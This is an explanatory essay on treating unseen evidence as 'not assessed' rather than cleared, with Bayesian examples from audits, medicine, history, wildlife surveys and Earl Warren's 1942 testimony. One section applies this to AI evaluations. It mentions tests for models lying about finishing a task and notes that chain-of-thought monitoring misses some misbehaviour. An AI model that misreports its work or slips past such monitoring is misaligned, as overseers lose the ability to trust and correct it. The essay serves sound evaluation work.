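# Missing evidence in investigations and AI evaluations: why "not seen" means unknown, not cleared

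## Missing evidence and how evidence is weighed

Missing evidence is information that bears on a question but that the person answering it has not seen. Detectives, doctors, courts, auditors and people who test artificial intelligence (AI) models regularly have to work without it. For example, a witness may die before anyone interviews her, or a company may lose a server log. An investigator who reaches a conclusion anyway has to decide what the gap means. Statisticians and philosophers still argue over when finding nothing is a reason to believe that nothing is there.

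A small invented example contains most of the difficulty. A company suspects that some of its staff cheat on travel expenses, and it gives an auditor a list of 100 claim files. A week later she reports that she found no fraud. She could have got there in at least three ways:

- (a) She read all 100 files.
- (b) She read 80. The other 20 were in a locked cabinet, and she never got the key.
- (c) She opened none of them.

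Her report is true in every case. In (a) she has a *null result*, which means that someone searched or tested and found nothing. In (b) she has a null result for 80 files, and the cabinet's contents are *unavailable evidence*, which may exist but which the investigator could not obtain. The files in (c) are *unexamined evidence*, because she could have looked at them and did not.

The evidence only "may exist" because the auditor knows the cabinet holds paper but not whether any of it bears on fraud. The cabinet might hold a forged invoice. Missing evidence can also be *exculpatory*, meaning that it tends to show that the suspected fact is false. For example, the cabinet might hold a hotel's apology for billing twice, which would clear the man whose claim in file 12 looked bad.

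Whether evidence counts as unavailable depends partly on whether the auditor tried other ways to get it. Under *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), issued by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, an auditor who cannot carry out one procedure has no "limitation on the scope" of her work if another procedure gets her sufficient evidence. So if the company's card statements would settle the same questions as the 20 locked files, and she never asked for the statements, she cannot claim that the locked files limited her audit. A *scope limitation*, in the sense that matters most for AI testing, is a restriction on what an investigator, auditor or evaluator may see or ask. IAASA uses the phrase more broadly, to cover destroyed records and an auditor appointed too late to watch a stock count, as well as managers who stop her from watching it.

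### Three verdicts

If the auditor cannot confirm the suspicion of fraud somewhere in the 100 files, she can reach one of three verdicts. *Shown false* means that she has evidence good enough to reject the suspicion. *Not shown* means that she examined relevant evidence and it neither confirmed the suspicion nor ruled it out. *Not assessed* means that nobody examined the evidence that could have shown whether there was fraud.

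Reading all 100 files supports "shown false", provided that a careful reader would notice fraud on paper (she would miss a perfect forgery). Opening none supports only "not assessed". If she reads 80 and the other 20 are in a locked cabinet, the same evidence supports different verdicts on different claims. For the 80 files she read, she can report "shown false" on the same proviso. The verdict is "not assessed" for the 20 in the cabinet and "not shown" for all 100 together. Anyone who quotes her verdict without stating the claim it applies to can turn a finding about 80 files into a finding about 100.

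Auditing rules distinguish between these situations. Under IAASA's standard, an auditor gives an *adverse opinion* when she has good evidence of errors that affect the accounts throughout. She gives a *disclaimer of opinion*, stating that she expresses no opinion on the accounts, when she could not get the evidence and any errors she missed could be just as widespread. Narrower problems lead to a *qualified opinion* in both situations, but the wording differs. She writes that the accounts are fair "except for the effects of" the problem if she found an error, or "except for the possible effects" if she could not get the evidence.

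Conservation biologists ran into the same problem with poorly studied species. The IUCN Red List of threatened species has two categories for species whose extinction risk has not been assessed, "Not Evaluated" and "Data Deficient" (IUCN, 2012). IUCN tells users not to treat species in either category as non-threatened. It adds that a data-deficient species may deserve the same attention as a threatened one until someone can assess it.

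IUCN also discourages assessors from using "Data Deficient" too freely. Even when a species is poorly known, visible loss of its habitat is often enough to place it in a threat category. Similarly, the auditor knows whose claims are in the cabinet and which manager approved them, so she has some basis for an opinion about files she has never read. Three verdicts are too coarse to express that opinion.

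### Degrees of belief and the update rule

People usually weigh evidence using probability, which here measures how strongly someone believes a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these strengths *degrees of belief*, or credences. A person can be 80% confident that a claim is true, and new evidence should raise or lower that figure systematically. This approach is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century British cleric.

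The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 on winning has a 7/12 chance of winning and a 5/12 chance of losing. Bayes' rule then reads:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The *prior odds* are the odds before the new evidence, and the *posterior odds* are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a hypothesis H and an observation E, the ratio is P(E | H) / P(E | not H), where the bar means "given".

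Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that a file contains fraud, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. She opens it and finds a taxi receipt with the total changed in pen. Say that 40% of fraudulent files contain a receipt altered like this, and 2% of honest ones do, because drivers sometimes correct a mistake. The likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 2, or 20. The posterior odds are therefore 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%, which is too low to support a finding of fraud.

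Those percentages are made up, but for a laboratory test, somebody can measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Examples, Tables, and Proof Sketches* gives the example of Joe, who is picked at random from a population in which 3% use heroin. He tests positive on a test that correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. Counting people shows why the rule works. Of 10,000 people like Joe, 300 are users, and 285 of those test positive. Of the other 9,700, 10% also test positive, which is 970 people. So 1,255 people test positive, and 285 of them, or about 23%, are users. The odds form gives the same answer, since 3 to 97 multiplied by 9.5 (95% divided by 10%) is 28.5 to 97.

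So the test is evidence that Joe uses heroin, even though he probably does not. People find this hard to accept, partly because "evidence for" has two senses. An observation that raises the probability of a claim is what the encyclopedia calls *incremental* evidence for it. The *total* evidence can still leave the claim unlikely. Someone who says there is "evidence of fraud", or no evidence of it, may mean either sense.

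People often disagree about the prior. A trusting auditor who starts at odds of 1 to 99 ends at about 17% after seeing the altered receipt, while a suspicious one who starts at 1 to 4 ends at about 83%. They can still agree completely about the receipt, which multiplied the odds by 20 for both of them. This is a large part of the rule's appeal, since likelihoods are usually easier to check than priors. But the rule doesn't settle which prior was right. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians also want it to be free of bias, but have trouble agreeing on what that requires.

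An observation can also be worthless as evidence. If honest and dishonest employees spill coffee at the same rate, a coffee stain on a receipt has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the employee is dishonest. The lack of any sign of dishonesty from 100 files that nobody opened has a likelihood ratio very close to 1, so it barely changes the odds.

### Two slogans

The statisticians Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between treatments. They pointed out that such a trial has usually only failed to find a difference, which is a much weaker result than finding that there is none.

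By the researchers' own reported calculation, a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins needed 1,800 patients, but it enrolled 100. If the difference they considered worthwhile existed, the trial had a 5% chance of producing a significant result. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. Similar mistakes made doctors slow to appreciate clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials of these drugs reached significance individually, but the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

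*You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) defends the opposing slogan, that absence of evidence *is* evidence of absence, using the example of lost keys. Someone who thinks the keys may be on the bookshelf, looks, and sees only books has good reason to believe they are somewhere else. Astronomers reasoned the same way about Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, and gave it up when they looked for it and did not find it. Brown and Key limit the inference to cases where one could reasonably expect to find evidence if the hypothesis were true, and where the method of looking is sound.

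These conditions resolve most of the conflict. Brown and Key are right about the auditor who read every file, while Altman and Bland are right about the auditor who opened none and about any search too weak to have found much. Quoting either slogan without describing the search leaves out the information needed to tell which one applies.

The conditions can still be hard to apply. Brown and Key use their argument to conclude that fish do not feel pain, because nobody has found in fish the neural circuits that pain requires in other vertebrates. Their critics reply that some unidentified part of the fish brain might do the same job. The two sides then disagree about whether anyone has searched in the right place, which the slogan cannot settle. Brown and Key answer that the burden of proof lies with the critics, which may be a fair rule for a debate but is not evidence about whether fish feel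 pain.

Their example of Senator Joseph McCarthy is stronger. He reportedly justified naming a man as a communist by saying that nothing in the files disproved the man's communist connections. McCarthy treated the lack of exculpatory evidence as support for the charge, but gave no reason to think that an innocent man's file would have contained such evidence.

The phrase "no evidence" is also ambiguous in ordinary speech. The essay *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* uses the example of Bigfoot, the legendary ape of the North American woods. "There is no evidence of Bigfoot" can mean that explorers searched and found nothing, or that nobody searched. A commenter on the essay added that there is some evidence, in the form of footprints and blurry sightings, but it is bad evidence. The commenter also noted that even if nobody had searched, hikers would sometimes have come across a real Bigfoot. Similarly,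 the lack of any sign of fraud from the unopened files is very weak evidence that there was none, because a large enough fraud might have come out through an angry supplier. Still, the first question to ask is the one Altman and Bland recommend, whether "no evidence" means that there is no information at all.

### The vocabulary of AI evaluation

That question often comes up with AI models. A *developer* is the company that builds and trains a model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A *third-party evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests the model or reviews the developer's safety claims. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that testers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Developers also run such tests, and usually publish the results with a new model in a document called a *system card*.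 According to *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, outsiders are brought in to confirm the developer's claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise.

Evaluators run two main kinds of test on a model. A *capability test* measures what the model can do, such as breaking into a computer network. A *behaviour test*, or "propensity evaluation", measures how likely the model is to act in a certain way, such as lying about having finished a task. A model may rarely do something it is able to do, so a reassuring result on a behaviour test is no evidence that the model lacks the ability.

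A model's *capability* is what it can do when used well, whether or not it does so by default. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and further training used to bring out its best performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, publishes a guide for outside testers. The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that weak elicitation can lead evaluators to underestimate a model badly. GPT-4, a model from 2023, at first seemed unable to play the video game Minecraft, but it could once researchers built supporting software around it. *Limitations*, part of a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, concludes that tests can confirm a capability but cannot conclusively prove that one is missing. Even the auditor who read all 100 files does not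 have conclusive proof. A failed test can fall well short of proof and still make it less likely that the model has the capability.

Three more terms concern the material that evaluators work from. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model at some point in its training. Developers often keep training after saving one, so the checkpoint an evaluator tests may differ from the model the public gets. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning that many models write out in ordinary language before they answer. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) describes reading it for signs of misbehaviour as potentially far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. But the chain of thought is not a complete record, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that this kind of monitoring misses some misbehaviour and could be weakened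 by changes in how developers build models. A *safety case* is a structured written argument, with evidence attached, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and its premises are often null results.

The distinctions in the expense files example also apply to AI evaluations. If a model fails a full set of hacking tasks run with good elicitation, the evaluator has a null result. If the developer withholds the version of the model without safety restrictions, evidence of what that version can do is unavailable. Tasks that the evaluator had the time and access to run but skipped are unexamined. Lack of time can also make evidence unavailable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with its Astra model before release. According to NPR, SecureBio cut back the scope of its assessment and ended up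 getting four. According to the voluntary standard under which SecureBio made the disclosure, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio's verdict on anything it dropped from its plan can only be "not assessed".

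## When silence or a failed search counts as evidence

The auditor in the expenses example changed her mind about a file because of something she saw, a taxi receipt with an altered total. The same rule applies to things that never turn up, but she needs two numbers to use it. Call *d* the probability that a report of trouble would reach her if her suspicion is true, and *f* the probability that one would reach her if it is false. Silence then has probability 1 − d if the suspicion is true and 1 − f if it is false, which gives:

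**likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − d) / (1 − f)**

Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee really spent three nights in a hotel. Three sources might reveal it if he didn't, and she hears from none of them.

- The hotel's accounts office checks her query against its register and writes back only if it finds a problem. It would catch a false claim 90% of the time. It would wrongly dispute an honest one 5% of the time, because clerks misspell names.
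- The company has an anonymous tip line that hardly anyone uses. A colleague would report a false claim 2% of the time, and someone with a grudge would report an honest one 0.1% of the time.
- The night porter would remember, but he has moved abroad and left no address, so no report from him can reach her either way.

| Source | d | f | Ratio of silence | Belief in fraud after silence | Belief in fraud after a report |
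|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel office | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.105 | about 10% | 95% |
| Tip line | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 49.5% | 95% |
| Night porter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | no report possible |

A complaint from the hotel would be about as damning as a call to the tip line, but their silence can differ greatly as evidence. If d is the chance that a source would report wrongdoing that had occurred, its silence can't multiply the odds of wrongdoing by less than 1 − d. A source that would report it only 2% of the time can therefore lower the odds by at most 2% by staying silent, however reliable its reports are.

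The result also depends on f. If the hotel office were so careless that it disputed 80% of honest claims, the ratio for its silence would be 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5, and she would still be 33% confident of fraud.

The porter's silence changes nothing because d and f are equal. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) makes the same point about Bertrand Russell's teapot, an imaginary teapot orbiting the Sun that is too small to detect from Earth. We would have no evidence of it whether or not it was there. The porter example assumes that his disappearance is unrelated to the fraud, which is not true of every missing witness.

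### Stephens's argument

The philosopher Christopher Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses this arithmetic against the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. In one of his examples, someone in a cabin looks for bear tracks in the snow and finds none. Stephens argues that this is evidence that no bear has visited recently, given three assumptions:

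1. *Uncertainty*: the person is not already certain that a bear came.
2. *Genuine evidence*: tracks are more probable if a bear came than if none did.
3. *Total evidence*: the person takes account of everything else he knows.

Evidence is genuine exactly when d is greater than f. Then 1 − d is smaller than 1 − f, so the ratio for silence is below 1 and belief in the bear has to fall. Anyone who accepts Bayes' rule and wants to keep the slogan has to deny one of the assumptions.

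The genuine evidence assumption sometimes fails. Stephens imagines that a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying in the cabin. Snow without tracks is then equally probable with or without a bear, so it is no longer evidence either way. The assumption also fails if nobody looks outside, since a person who doesn't look will see no tracks in either case. Stephens therefore accepts the slogan in the case of a drug whose side effects nobody has studied.

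He adds that the argument gives only the direction of the change, not its size, and that other evidence may outweigh it. This limitation matters because the change can be very small. The tip line meets all three of his assumptions, but its silence changes the auditor's estimate by only half a percentage point. Stephens applies the argument to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who used the slogan about intelligent life on other planets. If a signal from another civilisation is more likely when such civilisations exist, then hearing nothing is evidence against them. But if astronomers had only a tiny chance of noticing a signal by now, Sagan's mistake was small, about the same as that of an auditor who ignores the tip line's silence.

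### Arguments from ignorance

Logic textbooks have long listed the *argument from ignorance* as a fallacy. The standard example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" has a similar form, but people reasonably rely on such arguments after proper testing.

In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn (2004) conclude that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. In *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006), they locate the problem in the examples' content, since people widely accept arguments with the same structure. The strength of an argument from ignorance about a drug's safety then depends on the prior probability that the drug is toxic, the chance that a test would show a toxic effect if it were, and the chance that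 a test would show one if it were not.

This account also explains why a negative result often persuades people less than a positive one. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, work out when it should. Starting from even odds, a positive result deserves more confidence than a negative one if the test is better at passing safe drugs than at catching toxic ones, provided that the two rates add up to more than 100%. They think many clinical and psychological tests are like this. So is the hotel office, which passes 95% of honest claims and catches 90% of false ones. A complaint would make the auditor 95% confident of fraud, while silence makes her only 90% confident of honesty.

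The ghost argument uses a lack of *disproof* to support a positive claim. Hahn and colleagues show that even this can be good reasoning. Suppose you ask the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and she replies that he hasn't said he's not. If nobody has answered her email yet, you have learned nothing, but if everybody has, Smith is coming. In between, your confidence should rise with the share of people who have replied. Hahn and colleagues call a source *epistemically closed* if it would contain the relevant fact were the fact true. For example, if a railway timetable doesn't list Hatfield, the train doesn't stop there.

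There is nothing like a timetable for ghosts. Suppose that if ghosts don't exist, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone would have proved it by now, and that if they do exist, there is no chance. The lack of a proof then multiplies the odds that ghosts exist by 1 / 0.999, or about 1.001, which barely changes them. Senator McCarthy's argument from the lack of a disproof in a man's file is weak for the same reason.

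The philosopher Jonathan Adler defines the fallacy differently. In *Arguing from Ignorance*, Adler (1998) sets it out in three steps: nobody has proved the claim false, so it is possible, so it is reasonable to believe it. He attributes much of its appeal to slippery uses of the word "possible", and he wants to separate it from arguments about absent evidence. He also rejects the slogan, calling it "false in both detail and in spirit" in a later book quoted by Stephens.

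So the dispute is partly about which arguments should be called arguments from ignorance. Adler's version seems closer to what people do when they defend ghosts, since they rarely have any estimate of how often a disproof would appear. Oaksford and Hahn's version is more useful to an investigator because it identifies what she would have to find out to strengthen the argument.

### Silence in historical sources

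Historians use the same inference when a surviving text fails to mention an event. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, reports the conditions John Lange collected from older handbooks in 1966. The document must survive and not mention the event, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author could not have overlooked. Together these conditions bring d close to 1, but few documents meet them.

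A model by the philosopher Timothy McGrew, which Milstead sets out in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, estimates d by multiplying three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event, that he would have recorded it if he noticed it, and that this record would have survived and reached modern historians. If each is 0.9, d is about 0.73, and a historian who was 50% confident that the event did not happen becomes 79% confident after finding no record of it. If each is 0.67, d is about 0.30, and her confidence stays below 60%.

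The argument is weaker still when it depends on a long chain of sources. The Victorian writer Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's book is lost, so Cassels relied on the later church historian Eusebius, who does not report that Papias mentioned them. Milstead points out that this argument depends on six probabilities, three each for Papias and Eusebius. If all six are 0.95, the historian's confidence in the conclusion still reaches 79%. If all six are 0.6, it ends at about 51%, close to where she began.

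Sherlock Holmes makes a similar two-step inference in "Silver Blaze", a story in which someone takes a racehorse from its stable at night. As Duncan notes, nobody tells Holmes that the stable's dog was silent. He infers it because nobody mentions a bark, and then concludes from the silence that the dog knew the thief. But the dog might have been asleep, or drugged like the stable boy.

Duncan thinks Holmes's audience accepts the inference because Holmes is the one making it. Duncan criticises Stephens for leaving out the arguer and the audience, and observes that Bayes' rule cannot produce a number unless someone first supplies numbers. In historical cases those numbers are guesses, but a range of guesses is often enough to judge an argument's strength. If every plausible set of factors leaves the historian between 51% and 60% confident, the argument is weak even when an eminent scholar makes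 it.

Some historians are more confident. In *Arguments From Silence*, Brooks (2017) holds that nonexistence is the correct inference from silence, since silence is the only trace a nonexistent thing can leave in the record. But this establishes only that f is close to zero, and the strength of the argument depends mostly on d. Brooks also lists many reasons d may be low. A writer may leave something out because it is embarrassing, taboo, or too familiar to need saying. For example, the lack of tiger bones in elite Chinese graves does not prove that tigers were unknown in China, because burying tigers was not part of the ritual.

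He is more convincing when he says that an absence means more if it has sharp limits, as when an idea appears in texts only after a certain date. Silence can be weak evidence even when the source is famous and careful. *The Silence of Thucydides* (2020) examines the Greek historian's accounts of violent political conflicts and argues that his silence about such conflicts has far less value than scholars commonly assume.

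### "There is no good reason to think so"

People also draw conclusions from a lack of arguments. Someone might say that there is no good reason to think that leaving a fan on overnight is dangerous, and leave it on. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, show when this is legitimate. They consider how many good arguments for a claim exist, including undiscovered ones, and set four conditions:

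- The person is unsure how many good arguments exist.
- The more there are, the more probable the claim is.
- The more there are, the less likely she is to have found none.
- Once she knew how many there were, her failure to find any would tell her nothing more about the claim.

Finding no argument then makes it more likely that few exist, which makes the claim less probable. Suppose there is an even chance that one good argument exists that the fan is dangerous, and otherwise there is none. The fan has a 60% chance of being dangerous if the argument exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so she starts at 35%. She searches in a way that would find an existing argument half the time, and finds nothing. The chance that the argument exists falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and her belief that the fan is dangerous falls to about 27%. If she had never searched, she would have found nothing whether or not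 the argument existed, so her belief would have stayed at 35%.

An obvious objection is that a person who has found no good argument for God's existence may have found none against it either, and could use each gap to support the opposite conclusion. Eva and Hartmann accept that this strongly restricts the method. Counting only the missing arguments on one side ignores relevant evidence, which Stephens's total evidence assumption also forbids.

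Eva and Hartmann suggest an exception, following the philosopher N. R. Hanson, for claims that something exists. Hanson thought that a "proof" that there are no green goblins normally just means there is no good reason to believe in them, so there are no separate arguments against goblins to look for. They call his position controversial in the case of God. The exception also fits investigations poorly, because evidence against a charge usually can exist, such as an alibi or a hotel's apology for billing twice.

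### Evidence that nobody has looked at

Imagine that the auditor is 50% confident that the man in file 12 committed fraud. The locked cabinet may contain the hotel's apology, which would clear him completely. His friends say that she should lower her estimate, because the cabinet might clear him. His manager wants her to raise it, because the cabinet might contain something worse. Neither argument works, because her present belief must already equal the average of the beliefs she expects to hold after looking:

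**P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)**

Here H is the fraud and E is finding the apology. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the apology is in the cabinet. If she finds it, her belief in fraud drops to zero. If she looks and it isn't there, her belief must rise to 62.5%, because the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current 50% (0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). Her estimate of 50% therefore already allows for the chance that the apology is there, and lowering it before she looks would count that chance twice.

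This result is known as *conservation of expected evidence*. She knows that opening the cabinet will raise or lower her estimate, and she can guess the more likely direction, which here is up, but she cannot expect her estimate to change *on average*. If she works through the possibilities and finds that her estimate afterwards would average 40%, her figures contradict each other, and she should correct them now without waiting for the key.

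The result also applies only to her own expectations. A clerk who has seen inside the cabinet may know which way her belief will move, and if he hints at it, the hint is new evidence for her.

### Earl Warren and the missing sabotage

The same equation also shows why it is a mistake to treat a missing sign of guilt as proof of guilt. On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, told a congressional committee in San Francisco that Japanese Americans were a danger to the state (*Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*). He noted that California had seen no sabotage since the war began, which many people took to mean that none was planned. Warren called it "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He thought the saboteurs were waiting for a set date, because small attacks before then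 would have alerted the authorities.

*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, uses Warren's testimony to illustrate the error. A secret network might delay its sabotage, but a quiet few months are still more probable if there is no network. Warren would surely have taken actual sabotage as evidence of a network. If the absence of sabotage also raised his belief in one, his belief would rise whatever happened. For example, if he started at 50%, both possible later beliefs would be above 50%, so they could not average 50%, as they should.

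If Warren had insisted that a disciplined network would certainly wait, d would be zero. Silence would then count slightly in favour of a network, because without one a lone saboteur might still attack. But the ratio could not exceed 1 / (1 − f). If the chance of a lone attack was 5%, silence could raise a 20% belief in a network only to 21%. Yet Warren said the silence convinced him more than perhaps any other factor.

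His reasoning may have felt sound because it was partly right. Suppose he had started with a 10% belief in a patient network, 10% in an impatient one and 80% in none, and that an impatient network had only a 20% chance of staying quiet for eleven weeks. After the quiet weeks, those probabilities become 11%, 2% and 87%. If a network exists, it is now very probably a patient one, but the chance that one exists at all has fallen from 20% to 13%.

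Warren treated a second silence the same way. He had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about disloyalty. None had, and he found this almost unbelievable because German and Italian residents often came forward. But residents who knew of no plots would have had nothing to report. Warren also told the committee that state and local officers had been instructed to leave subversive activities to the FBI. Their failure to uncover a network was therefore weak evidence either way.

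The best test of Warren's theory had already taken place in Hawaii. He agreed with the committee's chairman that sabotage would come at the same time as an attack, so by his own account d should have been high in Hawaii, which had been attacked. In *Memo from Delos Emmons to John J. McCloy*, the army's commander in Hawaii told the assistant secretary of war that there had been no known acts of sabotage there.

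### "Unknown" does not mean 50%

The rule that investigators should treat unseen evidence as unknown may look too strict if silence nearly always carries a little information. The tip line's silence should lower the auditor's belief from 50% to 49.5%, and she misses that change if she treats the silence as "unknown". Small updates can also add up. A hundred silences like the tip line's would lower her belief from 50% to about 13% if they were independent, which they seldom are.

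The objection is correct for silences where d is greater than f, and she should make those updates, however small. But treating something as unknown means not changing the prior because of material nobody has seen. If she learns something about the gap itself, such as who locked the cabinet, she can use that as evidence. The rule forbids only updates that she cannot trace to a difference between d and f.

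If she cannot open the cabinet, she should keep her original estimate that each of the 20 files has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, which means expecting about one bad file among them. Raising each estimate to 50% just because the cabinet is locked would mean expecting ten. It would also multiply the odds of fraud in every file by 19, almost as much as the altered taxi receipt did.

Her written verdict on those files is still "not assessed", because the verdict covers what she examined and the 5% is only her belief. Keeping the prior also means keeping any mistake in it. The trusting auditor and the suspicious one will both keep their original estimates, so they will disagree about the cabinet at least until someone opens it.

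## How likely a search was to find what it sought

The hotel office and the tip line came with a ready-made figure for *d*, the chance that the auditor would hear of real trouble. When she searches for herself, she has to work the figure out. It depends on *coverage*, the share of the relevant places she looked in, and on *sensitivity*, the probability that she finds the thing when she looks in the right place and it is there. With coverage *c* and sensitivity *s*, she has a *c* × *s* chance of finding it. If she never raises a false alarm, *f* is zero, and so:

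**likelihood ratio of a null result = 1 − cs**

Suppose an informant tells her that one of the 100 files contains a forged invoice, and she thinks there is a 30% chance he is right. She reads 60 files chosen at random. A forgery this good would fool her half the time, and she rules out false alarms by phoning the supplier about anything suspicious. She finds nothing. The ratio is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7, so her belief falls from 30% to about 23%. Reading the other 40 files the same way would lower it only to about 18%.

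Coverage equals the share of files she read only if every file is equally likely to contain the forgery. If the informant says that the forgery concerns a sales trip, and the 60 files she read include every sales trip, her coverage is 100%. More often, people search where searching is easy. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) retells the joke about a drunk who dropped his key elsewhere but looks for it under a street lamp because the light is better there. Even if his sensitivity is excellent, his coverage is zero because the key is not in the area he searches.

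### Measuring sensitivity

The auditor guessed that a good forgery would fool her half the time. Wildlife biologists can measure this kind of miss rate because they often visit the same place several times. If they see a toad at a pond even once, toads live there, so every visit without a sighting was a miss.

In a hypothetical survey, biologists visit 100 ponds twice. They see toads at 32 ponds on the first visit, and at only 16 of those 32 on the second. Sensitivity is therefore about 50% per visit, so both visits will miss the toads at about a quarter of the ponds where toads live. If the biologists saw toads at 48 ponds altogether, those are about three-quarters of the ponds with toads, so the true number is about 64.

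MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues developed a general version of this method in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one* (2002). They estimated that American toads occupied 49% of 32 wetland sites in Maryland, although observers had recorded them at only about 34%. For spring peepers, the estimate was 85% and the observed share was 83%, so the same survey was much better at finding peepers than toads.

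Ward, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *Optimising monitoring efforts for secretive snakes*, used the method on grass snakes in Jersey, in the Channel Islands. They walked set routes and checked under objects they had laid out as shelter for snakes, an average of 95 objects per site. They saw snakes at 11 of 19 sites. A single visit to an occupied site had a 33% chance of finding a snake, so they needed about seven visits to be 95% sure of seeing one if any were there. Of the eight sites without a sighting, six had too few visits to meet that standard.

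Volunteers in Jersey's routine survey lay out only about ten objects per site. Ward and colleagues estimated that each visit at that level of effort has a sensitivity of 19% and that 15 visits are needed. The volunteers make four, which would miss the snakes at about 43% of the sites where they live.

After enough visits without seeing a snake, biologists report "95% confidence of absence", a phrase that is easy to misread. It means that they would probably have seen a snake if there were one, but it doesn't account for how likely a snake was in the first place. *Optimizing occupancy surveys by maximizing detection probability*, a study of Mediterranean amphibians, gives a formula that includes this prior probability. If each visit has a 33% chance of detecting snakes that are present, it takes ten visits without a sighting to lower the probability of snakes from 67% to below 5%, but only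 two if the probability starts at 10%.

The method will also miss snakes that never use the shelters or bask in the open, no matter how many visits surveyors make. If all the snakes at a site behave this way, its record will look exactly like that of an empty site.

### Shared blind spots

That site is an example of a *shared blind spot*, a flaw that makes every repetition of a test miss the same thing. Suppose a test is blind with probability *b*. A blind test always comes back clean, and a working one misses *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*. With no false alarms:

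**likelihood ratio of n null results = b + (1 − b)(1 − s)^n**

The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first never changes, so the ratio cannot fall below *b*.

For example, the auditor is 50% confident that an employee alters his receipts, and she runs them through software that detects changes in ink. If he is cheating, the software should flag half of his receipts. But there is a 20% chance that the office scanner blurs everything too much for the software to detect any change. The table shows her confidence that he is cheating after a run of receipts with no flags. The last column assumes that, when scans are clear, the software also mistakenly flags 5% of an honest employee's receipts.

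| Clean receipts in a row | Scans certain to be clear | 20% chance of blurred scans | Blurred scans possible, and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% | 23% |
| 60 | almost 0% | 17% | 46% |

In the third column her belief never falls below about 17%, even after a million receipts. In the last column it falls and then rises back towards 50%. Working software would have flagged about three in every 60 honest receipts, so the absence of any flags suggests that the scanner is faulty, in which case she has learned nothing about the employee.

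*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models how additional unanimous witnesses in a police line-up can reduce confidence in the suspect's guilt. If there is a 1% chance that the line-up is strongly biased towards him, that confidence never reaches 95% in the model, however many witnesses pick him out. After the first three unanimous identifications, each further one lowers it.

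Gunn and colleagues also apply the idea to a standard computer test that cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime. Each round of the test catches a non-prime at least 75% of the time, so 64 rounds should leave at most a 1 in 2^128 chance of error. But a cosmic ray could change one bit in the computer's memory and make the program accept every number. They estimate the chance of this at about 1 in 4 trillion over a month. That is more than a trillion trillion times the calculated chance of error, and running more rounds doesn't reduce it.

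A blind spot of this kind delayed the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. Two ships listened for a month for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. In 2010 French investigators asked a team of search analysts to map where the wreck might be. To account for the silence, the team estimated that the ships had a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range, and that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014, *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*).

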